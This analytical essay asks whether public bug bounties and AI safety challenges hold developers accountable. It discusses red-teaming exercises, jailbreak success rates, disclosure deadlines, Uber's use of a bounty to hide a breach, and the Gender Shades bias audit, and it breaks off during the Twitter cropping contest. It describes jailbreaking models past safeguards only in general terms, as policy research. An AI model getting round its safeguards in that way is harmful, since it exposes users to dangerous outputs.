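# Whether public bug bounties and safety challenges make AI developers more accountable

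## What accountability requires, and how bounties and challenges work

A bug bounty is an organisation's offer to pay outsiders who find faults in its systems and report them under stated rules. Software companies made the practice common, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) later adopted it. An AI developer may pay for reports of ordinary security holes in its servers or faults in the AI's behaviour, such as a chatbot giving out dangerous instructions it was meant to refuse. A safety challenge is a contest with the same aim, in which outsiders try to make the system fail, with a stated task, a deadline and a possible prize. Some programmes focus on unfair treatment of groups of people. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), an overview of these programmes, cites examples from Twitter, the US Department of Defense and the organisation Humane Intelligence.

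A developer that runs a public bug bounty or safety challenge invites strangers to look for evidence against its claims. This looks like accountability, but it can also be cheap advertising. To tell the two apart, we need a definition of accountability that a programme can fail to meet.

### Accountability, transparency and publicity

Politicians and companies use "accountability" for almost anything admirable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) compared the word to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition, a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator, a professional body or, more loosely, customers and the public. A developer that says its chatbot will not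 help anyone build a weapon is accountable for that statement if somebody can demand the evidence, ask why the tests left out a certain kind of request, conclude that the claim was false, and impose consequences on the developer.

Bovens had public bodies in mind, especially those of the European Union. A company running a voluntary programme fits the definition less easily because the definition requires an obligation to give an account. Bovens accepts informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as a voluntary audit, so being voluntary does not disqualify a bounty. But the actor must feel bound to come forward and must not be free to give whatever account it likes. A developer that publishes good results and withholds bad ones therefore does not meet the definition.

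Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the threat of a penalty. Some think it is enough for the actor to report, justify itself and debate. The duty to explain and justify is called answerability, and *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats it as the step before debate and consequences. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, even if they are never imposed, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information without commitment. He counts a ruined reputation as a consequence, as well as a fine. For example, the career of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner, collapsed under bad publicity after allegations of nepotism. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office can expose waste but usually has to leave stopping it to parliament. Someone who finds a fault in an AI system is in much the same position, because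 they cannot fine the developer but can inform people who might.

Transparency alone does not meet the definition of accountability, because documents can be public without any particular body examining them. Naurin (2017), in *The Puzzle of Transparency Reforms in the Council of the EU*, also separates transparency from publicity, as he did in 2006 and, with Lindstedt, in 2010. Transparency means that information is available to those willing to look for it, while publicity means that the information has spread and people have taken it in. The Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states make law, has released thousands of documents and regularly broadcasts its deliberations, yet scholars still rank it among the most secretive legislatures in the world. Naurin argues that this is because the Council releases records of its process but little about its reasons, and holds no open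 debate that would bring those reasons to a wider audience.

The same gaps can occur in AI testing. A developer that posts a 200-page test record nobody reads is transparent, but the record gets no publicity. A developer can also get publicity with hardly any transparency if it announces a large prize and says nobody broke its system, but keeps the entries private. Or it might publish how many reports it received and paid for without explaining why it rejected the others, which repeats the Council's failing. The developer isn't accountable in any of these cases until somebody can make it explain itself.

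Publication can change conduct even before anyone acts on it. Bovens notes that when school inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports online, there was little evidence that many parents used them, but head teachers increasingly felt that they had to account for themselves in public. A large turnout at a contest is weaker evidence of accountability, since ten thousand people can attack a model without obliging the developer to explain itself to anyone. Bovens separates participation from accountability. Consultation brings in people's views before a decision, whereas accountability means having to give reasons for past conduct.

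### One report's way through a bounty

A developer that runs a bounty first sets its scope, which covers the systems outsiders may test, how they may test them, and which faults earn money. *AI Safety Bounties* (2023), Patrick Levermore's study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, quotes the bounty company HackerOne on how some organisations keep parts of their systems off limits. An AI developer might pay only for a technique that gets a chatbot to answer a whole range of forbidden requests. If a tester finds a way past the safeguards that works on only one topic, the report falls outside the scope and may go no further, however dangerous the topic.

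If the trick is in scope, the tester submits a report describing the fault, how serious it is and how to reproduce it. The programme's terms may also require the tester to keep the finding private. Reports then go through triage, a first sorting into valid, invalid, duplicate and urgent. The developer's staff can do this, or the developer can hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. *The platformization of cybersecurity* describes these platforms as intermediaries that make their money by selling bounty programmes to organisations and connecting them with independent hackers.

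Software bugs are fairly simple to judge because an engineer can repeat the steps and see whether the flaw is there, but judging AI faults depends more on opinion. When OpenAI ran a feedback contest in 2022, an internal panel chose 20 winners from 1,500 entries, partly by how novel each entry was and how much it helped the company understand real-world risks. A different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. After talking with people who had organised AI prizes, Levermore got the impression that such criteria make established researchers less willing to trust a contest and take part.

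The developer then pays according to a severity scale it wrote and decides whether to fix the flaw. A patch often fixes a flaw in ordinary software, but a flaw in a model may have to wait for a later version, and the developer may have no fix ready. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) suggested that paying for reports of such flaws can still make sense, because users benefit from an accurate account of what a system gets wrong.

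Publication, if it happens, is the last step. Under coordinated disclosure, the tester tells the developer first and publishes once a fix exists or an agreed period has ended. By 2020, computer security had customs for such disclosure but no consensus, and Brundage and colleagues saw nothing comparable in AI. A developer can also publish a redacted selection of the findings or forbid publication altogether.

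So the developer has discretion at all seven steps. It writes the scope and the submission form, employs or hires the people who sort and judge reports, sets the payment, chooses the remedy and can write the rules on publication. The tester decides only whether to report and, where the terms and the law allow it, whether to publish. Publishing is the tester's only way to put pressure on a developer that does nothing, so a rule against publishing removes the only consequence in the process.

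A contest has one task, one closing date and a result, and a result such as "nobody broke it" is easy to announce. A standing bounty has no final result to announce, but it is better for maintenance because it brings in reports for as long as it runs, including reports on versions of the system built after it opened.

Programmes also differ in whom they admit. A private programme admits only invited testers, often under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to publish what they find or see. This can allow deeper testing. Levermore, for example, proposes inviting about 20 vetted testers for a week and giving them access to a developer's internal models, and he expects more novel findings from them than from an open crowd. A public programme admits anybody, and contracts and personal ties constrain strangers less. But submissions to an openly advertised bounty may still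 stay private, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and without explicit rules for handling them "such programs will provide little assurance".

### The case for paying outsiders

Without a bounty, an outsider who finds something wrong with an AI system has little reward for reporting it and no formal way to do so. Brundage and colleagues set out to solve this problem. Investigative journalists and civil society groups had played the main part in exposing biased systems, and consumers had complained on social media and in the press. A bounty offers a legal route and some money, so more people look for problems and are more likely to find evidence that confirms or refutes a developer's claims. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) supports this with the history of computer security, where vendors and outside researchers were hostile to each other at first. Bounties and agreed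 disclosure gave researchers an income and companies time to repair faults before the public heard of them. On this account, the systems became more secure, and trust grew in the companies that seriously maintained their programmes.

Rethink Priorities also argues that bounty hunters are more independent than employees. Employees who test their employer's product, or their colleagues' work, have reasons to be lenient, while a bounty hunter gets paid for finding something wrong. A varied crowd also tends to find different kinds of faults than an internal team does. Bounties are also cheap. OpenAI's 2022 contest offered $10,000 in credits for its own models, or about $7 per entry. But one researcher told Levermore that none of the entries had given OpenAI's researchers a valuable update, and mainly blamed the way the company had set up the contest.

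Levermore expects less from AI bounties than from software bounties, chiefly because faults in a model are harder to fix, but still recommends trying them. In his preferred design, an independent organisation defines beforehand which behaviours would reveal a dangerous capability, offers up to $1 million to anyone who elicits one, and by default publishes every submission that is safe to publish. The developer would therefore not decide what is tested, which submissions succeed, or which findings become public. Levermore estimates that a trial would cost up to $500,000 and take about four months of staff time, which a large AI company could easily afford. Getting developers' consent is harder than funding a trial. Levermore wants them to cooperate, and warns that a bounty on their models without their agreement could damage trust between them and the organisers.

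### Theatre and control

Red teaming means testing a plan or a system by taking the attacker's side. Bounties and safety challenges open that work to outsiders, but critics have questioned how much it changes. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six publicly reported exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several companies' models at the hacker conference DEF CON. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The organisers shared specific examples of the harmful behaviour in only half of the cases, and no standard required anyone to report what they had fixed, so Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether the developers had dealt with the risks. They concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for every possible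 risk "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people more than they protect them.

They also found a reason that models were not held back. An internal team may never recommend it, because such advice conflicts with the team's interests. External testers might recommend it but often have no power to make it happen. Time limits also shape the findings. At live events and on crowdworking platforms, where a task took about 30 to 50 minutes, people went for harms that were easy to produce, and harder ones could go entirely untested.

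The six cases do not fully support the word "theater". Only the DEF CON event resembled a public challenge, so the evidence applies to bounties mostly by analogy. A release that went ahead does not prove that the test was for show, since the developer may have fixed the fault first. In every case, red teaming also exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The complaint about records still holds, because outsiders could not check the repairs, and a forum must be able to check them in order to judge. Feffer and colleagues responded with a list of questions for organisers, including who will see the reports and who is responsible for the fix. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticised the practice on other grounds, finding that it still focused on technical weaknesses in models and neglected the wider setting in which people use them.

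Other critics worry that bounties are too effective at keeping people quiet. Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens interviewed hackers for *Bounty Everything* (2022), published by the research institute Data & Society. They describe bounty hunters as gig workers, paid by the piece, who lack the job security and access of a company's own security staff. Fewer than 1% of the accounts on HackerOne had ever earned a cash prize, according to Levermore. In *Report Launch*, a post announcing the study, Stevens wrote of an industry that "encloses flaws and relies on vulnerable workers to fix vulnerable systems". The enclosing matters most for accountability, because a company that buys a finding on condition of silence can keep it from everyone else who might want an explanation.

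Levermore, who favours bounties, sees the same danger. People already post examples of misbehaving chatbots online for free. If a programme pays them to send those examples to the developer in confidence, the public may see fewer failures than it would without one. OpenAI had released none of the entries to its 2022 contest when he wrote. He proposes that the developer announce a disclosure policy before the contest, because afterwards it will have reasons not to disclose.

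It is hard to establish how many findings bounties suppress in practice. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023) points out that earlier research relied on the programmes' own data, such as vulnerability reports and payments. Those data omit findings that hunters decided not to submit.

### Selective publication

A developer's silence misleads people most when it is selective. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers have, by default, an incentive to report mostly or only the good outcomes of their work. A small calculation shows how much a developer can mislead people this way without making a false statement.

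Imagine a mediocre system, such that any contest has an even chance of finding a break. The developer runs five contests in private and plans to advertise a clean one. If the contests are independent of one another, the chance that all five find a break is 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 3%. The chance of at least one clean result is therefore

1 − 0.5^5 = 0.96875,

or about 97%. Even a poor system, which each contest breaks with a probability of 80%, would yield something to advertise two times in three (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67).

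A reader of the advertisement can't tell whether the system is the mediocre one or a good one that a contest breaks only 10% of the time. The good system would almost always produce at least one clean result in five contests, but the mediocre one would do so 97% of the time. The advertisement is therefore very weak evidence of quality. A reader who thought the two systems equally likely should raise the probability of the good one from 50% to only about 51%.

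A clean result would be stronger evidence if the developer had announced a single contest beforehand and promised to publish the outcome whatever it was. The good system passes 90% of the time and the mediocre one 50%, so the same reader could be 64% confident that the system is the good one. If the developer had announced five contests and published five clean results, the reader's confidence would rise to 95%, because a mediocre system would pass all five only about 3% of the time.

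Announcing every contest in advance tells outsiders how many there are, so they can ask about any result that isn't published. Without that announcement, they would have to trust the developer's later assurance that it had published everything. The announcement must also define what counts as a break, or the developer could later declare an awkward finding out of scope. The developer must then publish all the results, because readers need to see the failures next to the successes.

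Real contests on one system are not independent, since the next group is likely to find the same weakness as the last, and this lowers the 97%. A developer could raise it again by shortening the time, cutting the prize or narrowing the task from one private contest to the next. Even when a developer honestly publishes a clean result, there is still a statistical question about how much it proves about the system. This question arises in practice with Anthropic's public contest of February 2025.

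### Five questions for any programme

Applying Bovens's definition of accountability to the seven steps of a bounty yields five questions. All five apply to each case that follows, from software security to the withdrawal of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

1. Who set the task? A forum must be able to ask its own questions. A developer that writes the scope alone chooses which questions it will hear.
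2. Who judged? The verdict on whether a system failed belongs to the forum, or at least to someone whose pay and position do not depend on the answer.
3. Who could publish? Information has to reach people outside the programme before a regulator, a customer or a court can do anything with it. This covers the tester's freedom to speak as well as the developer's promise to release results.
4. Did the developer have to respond? Answerability begins here. A developer that may ignore a valid report, or close it without reasons, is receiving advice.
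5. What followed if it did not? The consequence can be a fine, a lost contract, a ban or a public embarrassment, and the possibility of it may be enough.

Good answers to some of these questions do not make up for bad answers to others. If outsiders set the task, judge the results and publish everything, but the developer can ignore the findings without consequence, the arrangement provides only transparency. A developer that runs its tests entirely in-house can come closer to accountability if a regulator can demand the records, question the people who made them and stop the release.

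## Software security: disclosure deadlines and the bounty Uber used to hide a breach

Software companies have run bounties for longer than AI developers have, so there is more evidence about how they handle the reports they receive. The best measurements are less about payment than about whether a company fixes a fault faster when the public knows about it or soon will.

### Whether publication speeds up repairs

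*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated how publishing a vulnerability, a fault an attacker can exploit, changed the time a vendor took to release a patch. The study combined records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates disclosure, and the security website SecurityFocus. At any given moment, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to patch a vulnerability that was already public as one that was still secret.

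This figure compares rates, which are easier to picture as waiting times. If a vendor has a 1% chance each day of patching a secret fault, the average wait is 100 days. Multiplying that daily chance by two and a half cuts the average wait to 40 days. Real vendors don't work at a constant rate, but the example gives an idea of the effect's size.

The effect of public disclosure on patching speed is hard to isolate because people don't choose at random which faults to publish. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalyzes data covering 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had released. In the raw data, publicly disclosed faults stayed unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The blogger suspected that people report the most dangerous faults privately and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting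 for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concluded that patches for privately reported faults took 35% longer on average, or 63% longer in a revised version of the model.

The blogger seems to have read the model backwards. It was a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance of a patch at a given moment, so a positive number for private reports means their patches came sooner. In the first version of the model, the number for a fault of typical severity is positive in 2001 and 2002 and negative in 2003. The blogger also called the model's quality "very poor". The reanalysis therefore does not support the finding of Arora and colleagues, and it suggests that the answer may depend on the year and on which faults people choose to publish. The estimate by Arora and colleagues is still more careful, but it describes vendors of two decades ago.

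### Project Zero's deadline

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, has applied the same idea as a fixed rule. Its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when a fault became public. Vendors took over six months to fix many faults and never fixed some others, according to the team's FAQ (Project Zero, 2019). The team therefore began to give each vendor 90 days, after which it would publish the technical details whether or not a patch existed.

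Project Zero counted 1,927 faults from February 2015, when it introduced a 14-day grace period for patches that were nearly ready, to July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. Its figure of 96.9% fixed under deadline includes the patches that needed the grace period.

These numbers alone don't show how many faults vendors would have fixed within 90 days without a deadline, because there is no comparison group. But Project Zero reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Given these changes and the slow repairs of the earlier decade, the deadline probably had an effect, though its size is uncertain.

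Project Zero tightened its rules in November 2026. Under the old policy, a vendor that met the deadline got another 30 days before publication so that users could install the patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that this delay no longer protects anyone, because attackers with AI can work out a fault from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero now publishes every fault 90 days after reporting it, even if the vendor fixes it sooner. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

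Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows only seven days for a fix when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. It also allows delays to prevent harm on a very large scale, and the team has granted five in 12 years. For example, it waited 216 days before disclosing Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in computer processors.

Publishing an unfixed fault can help criminals. Project Zero traditionally argued that a report usually describes only one of the faults an attacker must chain together, and that anyone able to build the rest of the chain could probably manage without the report. AI weakens this argument by making faults faster and easier to exploit, but it also makes secrecy less useful because attackers are more likely to find the same fault themselves. Vendors told Project Zero that abruptly shortening the disclosure period would expose users while companies were still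 improving their processes. They also warned that companies might fix the faults Project Zero reported before more serious ones, or stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. The team is therefore shortening the period in stages.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published the vendor's name, the product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of making a report (Willis, 2025). This lets customers know that the vendor has a fault to fix without revealing to attackers how to exploit it, and it stops the vendor from pretending that no report exists.

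On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six overdue faults, five of them in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. Three of the Pixel reports were more than seven months old. The list is good evidence that the team does not spare its employer. It is also evidence that publicity has limited effect, since Google had left those faults unfixed long after the deadline passed.

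Project Zero does well on the first three of the five questions. It chooses what to examine, judges the fault and decides when to publish. If a vendor refuses to fix something, the team publishes the details and its own assessment of the vendor's response. The vendor has no legal duty to reply, but it knows when its customers will be able to ask why it didn't. Project Zero can do this because Google pays its researchers' salaries. A bounty hunter who needs the vendor's money has to accept the vendor's terms, which may forbid publication.

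### How Uber used its bounty to hide a breach

In 2014 a hacker found a key to Uber's cloud storage in code on a public website and used it to download sensitive information about tens of thousands of the ride-hailing company's drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, opened an investigation into Uber's data security and what the company had told people about it. *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), Judge Margaret McKeown's opinion for a federal appeals court, describes what happened next.

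Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer in 2015. He presented to the FTC's staff, testified about how Uber encrypted its data and supervised some of its written answers. In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private code, found the same type of key and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Instead, Sullivan and a group of staff tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign NDAs. The NDAs described the break-in as research under Uber's bug bounty programme and didn't mention that the hackers had downloaded data. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in return for their signatures and a promise to delete the data. They first signed with pseudonyms, and Uber had them sign again after it discovered their real names.

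Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, about the agreement but did not tell Uber's general counsel. Sullivan also approved new statements to the FTC that the stored data was encrypted, although the breach had just shown that some of it was not.

Uber kept the breach secret for about a year. In the autumn of 2017 it appointed a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Sullivan told him about the incident but falsely said that the hackers had taken no data. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach publicly.

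The FTC then withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber, added the 2016 breach to its complaint and prepared a new settlement with more reporting duties. Federal prosecutors charged one of the hackers, who pleaded guilty in 2019. They also charged Sullivan, and in October 2022 a jury found him guilty of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, the crime of concealing a known felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and fined him $50,000 (Business Law Today, 2025), half of what Uber had paid the hackers.

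Sullivan appealed, arguing among other things that the NDA had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, so there was no longer a felony to conceal. The court rejected this in March 2025, holding that permission has to exist at the moment of access. McKeown pointed out that the opposite rule would endanger honest bounty hunters, because a company that could grant permission retroactively could also withdraw it retroactively. It could also encourage extortion, since thieves could take data and then demand a bounty agreement as part of the ransom. The court refused a rehearing in November 2025, and the US Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 29 June includes Sullivan's petition among those denied.

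Companies often ask bounty hunters to keep quiet while they repair a fault, so secrecy alone did not make Uber's payment a crime. But these hackers had entered Uber's systems without permission and stolen personal data, and the contract misdescribed what they had done by calling them researchers. Uber then withheld the incident from the FTC, which was investigating this kind of failure. At the appeal, nobody disputed that Uber had a duty to tell the FTC. The obstruction charge depended on the FTC's open proceeding, so a company that buys silence about a fault when nobody is investigating it may face no such charge.

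The FTC was a strong forum by Bovens's standards. It could question Uber's officers under oath and impose conditions on the company, yet it accepted false answers because the only outsiders who knew about the breach had signed NDAs. The breach came to light because Uber changed its chief executive. If Kalanick had stayed in the job, the agency might have closed its case on the original terms.

### Buying silence and postponing repairs

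Critics of private bounties think that less extreme versions of this bargain are common. One of the best-known critics is Katie Moussouris, who helped set up Microsoft's first bounty programmes and in 2026 reviewed the outside report on Claude Fable 5. She has long argued that companies use bounties with NDAs to buy silence, and that many start paying outsiders before they have enough staff to fix what the outsiders find. A bounty can then become a substitute for building safer software, as the company pays for faults one at a time without addressing their cause.

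Uber's history fits this argument well. The 2016 hackers got in with the same type of key as the 2014 hacker, and found it in a similar place. Uber had a bounty programme and a highly regarded security chief, and was under federal investigation, but it had not stopped its staff from leaving keys in code, and paying the hackers $100,000 did nothing to fix that.

Bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd reply that a private programme is a sensible place to start. A company can learn to handle reports from a few invited hackers before it opens the programme to everyone, and confidentiality protects users until a patch is ready. A company would probably mishandle thousands of reports on its first day, and publishing the details of an unpatched fault is risky. But these reasons justify confidentiality only for a limited time. If the programme never opens and the NDA never expires, the company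 faces no outside pressure to finish the repair.

Project Zero's experience supports Moussouris on this point. Its researchers saw little improvement in how vendors tested and released patches as long as the vendors controlled the timing. The team says vendors sorted its reports more carefully and released fixes sooner when they had a deadline. So outside pressure seems to have led to some of the internal work Moussouris wants companies to do. A bounty could have a similar effect if its terms let the hunter publish after a fixed period.

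### More reports than anyone can read

All of these arrangements depend on somebody at the company reading the reports. Reading them became harder in 2025 and 2026, as AI made it easy to produce long, convincing reports of faults that don't exist. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used by a huge number of devices and websites, ended their bounty at the end of January 2026 after receiving a large number of such reports.

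Bad reports quickly take up a small team's time. Suppose a maintainer needs one hour to check a report. If one report in four is real, finding each real fault takes four hours on average. If one in 20 is real, it takes 20 hours, which a volunteer with a day job may not have in a month. Ending the payments removes a reason to send in bad reports, but it also removes the reward for careful work.

Genuine reports have multiplied too. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. According to the team's public record, it reported 14 faults in Apple's image-handling software on 25 August 2026. Apple had fixed four of them by early November, two after 20 days and two after 62.

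Project Zero also had trouble keeping up with its own procedure. It used to agree with each vendor on whether a fault counted as fixed, which often took several rounds of messages, and Silvanovich says this was "quickly becoming unmanageable". Under the November 2026 policy, the team still records whether a vendor has fixed a fault, but publication no longer depends on that, so both sides can automate more of the process.

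A company with too many bug reports to read can't explain what it did about them, so its bounty doesn't make it accountable. Outsiders also can't tell an overloaded company from one that ignores criticism on purpose, because in both cases the hunter hears nothing or gets a standard rejection. The overload might even suit the company, which can blame the volume of reports for its failure to act on an awkward one.

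A publication deadline helps because it runs whether or not the company has opened the report, but it only works if the report is sound. Silvanovich notes that the policy assumes Project Zero's high standards, and that vendors may reasonably treat poor reports differently. If thousands of strangers set deadlines for machine-written reports, companies would learn to ignore both. Somebody has to check the findings before they can put pressure on a company. Project Zero checks its own, at Google's expense, while most bounties leave the checking to the company that has the most to lose from a valid report.

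AI may also reduce the work of checking reports. For ordinary software, a machine can often run the steps in a report to test whether the program fails. A company could use AI for the first round of sorting and publish how many reports it received, rejected and left unread, so that outsiders would at least know whether it was keeping up.

### From software faults to AI models

Disclosure deadlines work for faults in AI developers' ordinary servers and code as they do for anyone else's. The Uber case is also relevant to AI developers, especially where their bounties come with NDAs. McKeown's court did not decide whether a bounty programme gives qualified researchers permission in advance to enter protected computers, so testers who rely on a developer's published rules have no clear answer from that court.

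Deadlines are harder to apply to faults in a model's behaviour, because many of these faults appear only some of the time. An engineer who patches ordinary software can often check that the attack no longer works. But a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, might work only once in 100 attempts even before any fix. After the developer retrains the model, it might work less often, or only with different wording.

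Suppose the developer says it has fixed such a jailbreak, and a tester tries it 100 times without success. If the retraining had changed nothing and each attempt still had a 1% chance of working, the tester would see no successes with a probability of

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

A worthless repair would therefore pass the test more than a third of the time. The tester would need about 300 failed attempts to reduce that probability to 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to the wording the tester tried. A jailbreak that works once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly go undetected, but a chatbot with millions of users could still produce the dangerous answer many times a day.

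Developers and testers would therefore have to agree beforehand on what counts as a repair, for example a jailbreak success rate below a set level over a set number of attempts. Otherwise they would repeat Project Zero's arguments with vendors, with even less chance of settling them. They could also copy the team's solution and set a date for publication whether or not the developer has repaired the fault. On that date the developer would have to explain what it had tried, how often the jailbreak still worked and why it kept the model available.

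Deciding what to publish is harder. Project Zero could argue that releasing the details of an unpatched flaw did little damage, because a patch usually followed soon and attackers still had a lot of work to do. A jailbreak may have no patch coming, and using it may take no more skill than copying a paragraph of text, so publishing it in full could do lasting harm. A possible compromise, based on the notices Project Zero issues within a week of a report, is for the tester to publish the model's name, the date, and the type, severity and frequency of the failure. The exact prompts would go only to the developer and to an independent body able to check them. The public could then ask the developer for an explanation without learning how to repeat the attack.

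## Bias tests made public: the Gender Shades audit and Twitter's image-cropping contest

Publishing a jailbreak can help someone use it, but publishing evidence of bias rarely helps anyone exploit the bias. A tester who finds that a program makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others can therefore usually release the full results and let outsiders repeat the test. In 2018, researchers published the Gender Shades audit, which tested software from three companies without asking them. Three years later Twitter, now X, held a contest that paid outsiders for finding bias in its image-cropping software.

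### An audit nobody invited

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that guesses from a photograph whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, offered this software to developers to build into their own products. None of the companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on the existing test sets.

Customers would have learned little about dark-skinned women from those test sets, because the sets included so few. Dark-skinned women made up 4.4% of the 500 people in one US government collection. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Together, these countries have many women in parliament and a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type, and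 dark-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

In the April and May 2017 tests, Microsoft's software misclassified 20.8% of the dark-skinned women, Face++'s 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%. None misclassified more than 0.8% of the light-skinned men.

A company could hide a gap like this by reporting one overall figure. Microsoft's error rates were 20.8% for dark-skinned women, 6.0% for dark-skinned men, 1.7% for light-skinned women and zero for light-skinned men. Weighting each rate by the group's share of the new test set gives the overall error:

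0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0 ≈ 6.3%.

If the same software made mistakes at the same rates on the government collection, where almost 60% of the people were light-skinned men, its overall error would be

0.044 × 20.8 + 0.160 × 6.0 + 0.202 × 1.7 + 0.594 × 0 ≈ 2.2%.

The software is equally biased in both calculations but looks almost three times as accurate in the second. Whoever picks the photographs decides much of the result, so it matters who sets the task.

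Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether poorer photographs of the African members could explain the pattern. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and the members had the widest range of skin types. The pattern held, and the only people Microsoft's software misclassified there were dark-skinned women.

The researchers needed no special access, because any developer could use the products. Testing products this way risks breaking a company's terms of service, or even American computer-crime law. The researchers also borrowed coordinated disclosure from software security. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper with the companies' names left out. The New York Times published the names on 9 February 2018, so the companies had about seven weeks to prepare a response or fix their products.

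### What the companies did next

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They had not shared the photographs with any of the companies in the meantime. But the first paper gave enough detail for a company to rebuild the set, so they could not rule out that some products had been tuned to this test. The table shows the percentage of faces each product got wrong.

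| Product | In the first audit? | Dark-skinned women, 2017 | Dark-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | No | no test | 22.5 | no test | 6.6 |
| Amazon | No | no test | 31.4 | no test | 8.7 |

Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their error rates may have fallen, risen or stayed the same since then. The results therefore can't show that only the named companies improved. Raji and Buolamwini also chose the two deliberately, Amazon because police forces were using its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos already knew about the problem, which makes it a poor stand-in for a company the audit never reached.

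The companies' own statements are better evidence that the audit caused the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced new versions. IBM released its version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. Error rates fell most for dark-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to, though partly because the rates for light-skinned men were already close to zero. The audit very probably sped up these improvements, but it is not known how much the companies would have improved their systems without it.

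Raji and Buolamwini thought it helped to name several companies together, because once one reacts, the others have to keep up. Microsoft's and Megvii's releases came a day apart, which fits this idea but could be a coincidence. No company in the study was named alone, so the results can't separate the effect of competitive pressure from that of embarrassment over bad press.

IBM also disputed the size of the problem. It ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for dark-skinned women, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only the guesses its software made with more than 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every guess. A customer who used all of the software's answers would have seen an error rate closer to 17%. The researchers could show where IBM's number came from because they had their own test set and a published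 method, whereas someone who reports a fault through a company's bounty usually has to accept the company's count.

The researchers were not entirely independent, though. The published paper lists Gebru as working at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's product had the lowest overall error. Buolamwini also co-wrote the study that measured the effect of her own audit. The fixed method makes favouritism unlikely, but having someone else do the second study would have been stricter.

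Fixing the reported fault did not make facial recognition fair. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, it found 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. To gather more varied faces, IBM took photographs from Flickr whose subjects had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon did not say they would stop or pause sales to the police until June 2020, after mass protests for racial equality. Campaigners and a US senator had cited the audit by then, but crediting it with those decisions would overstate its influence.

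### A contest over a tool already on its way out

In September 2020, Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, posted on Twitter that its photo previews favoured his face over a Black colleague's. A program created the previews by predicting where people would look first and cropping the picture around that point. Other users began testing the program with their own photographs. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) notes that many had some technical skill but few had relevant knowledge of algorithms.

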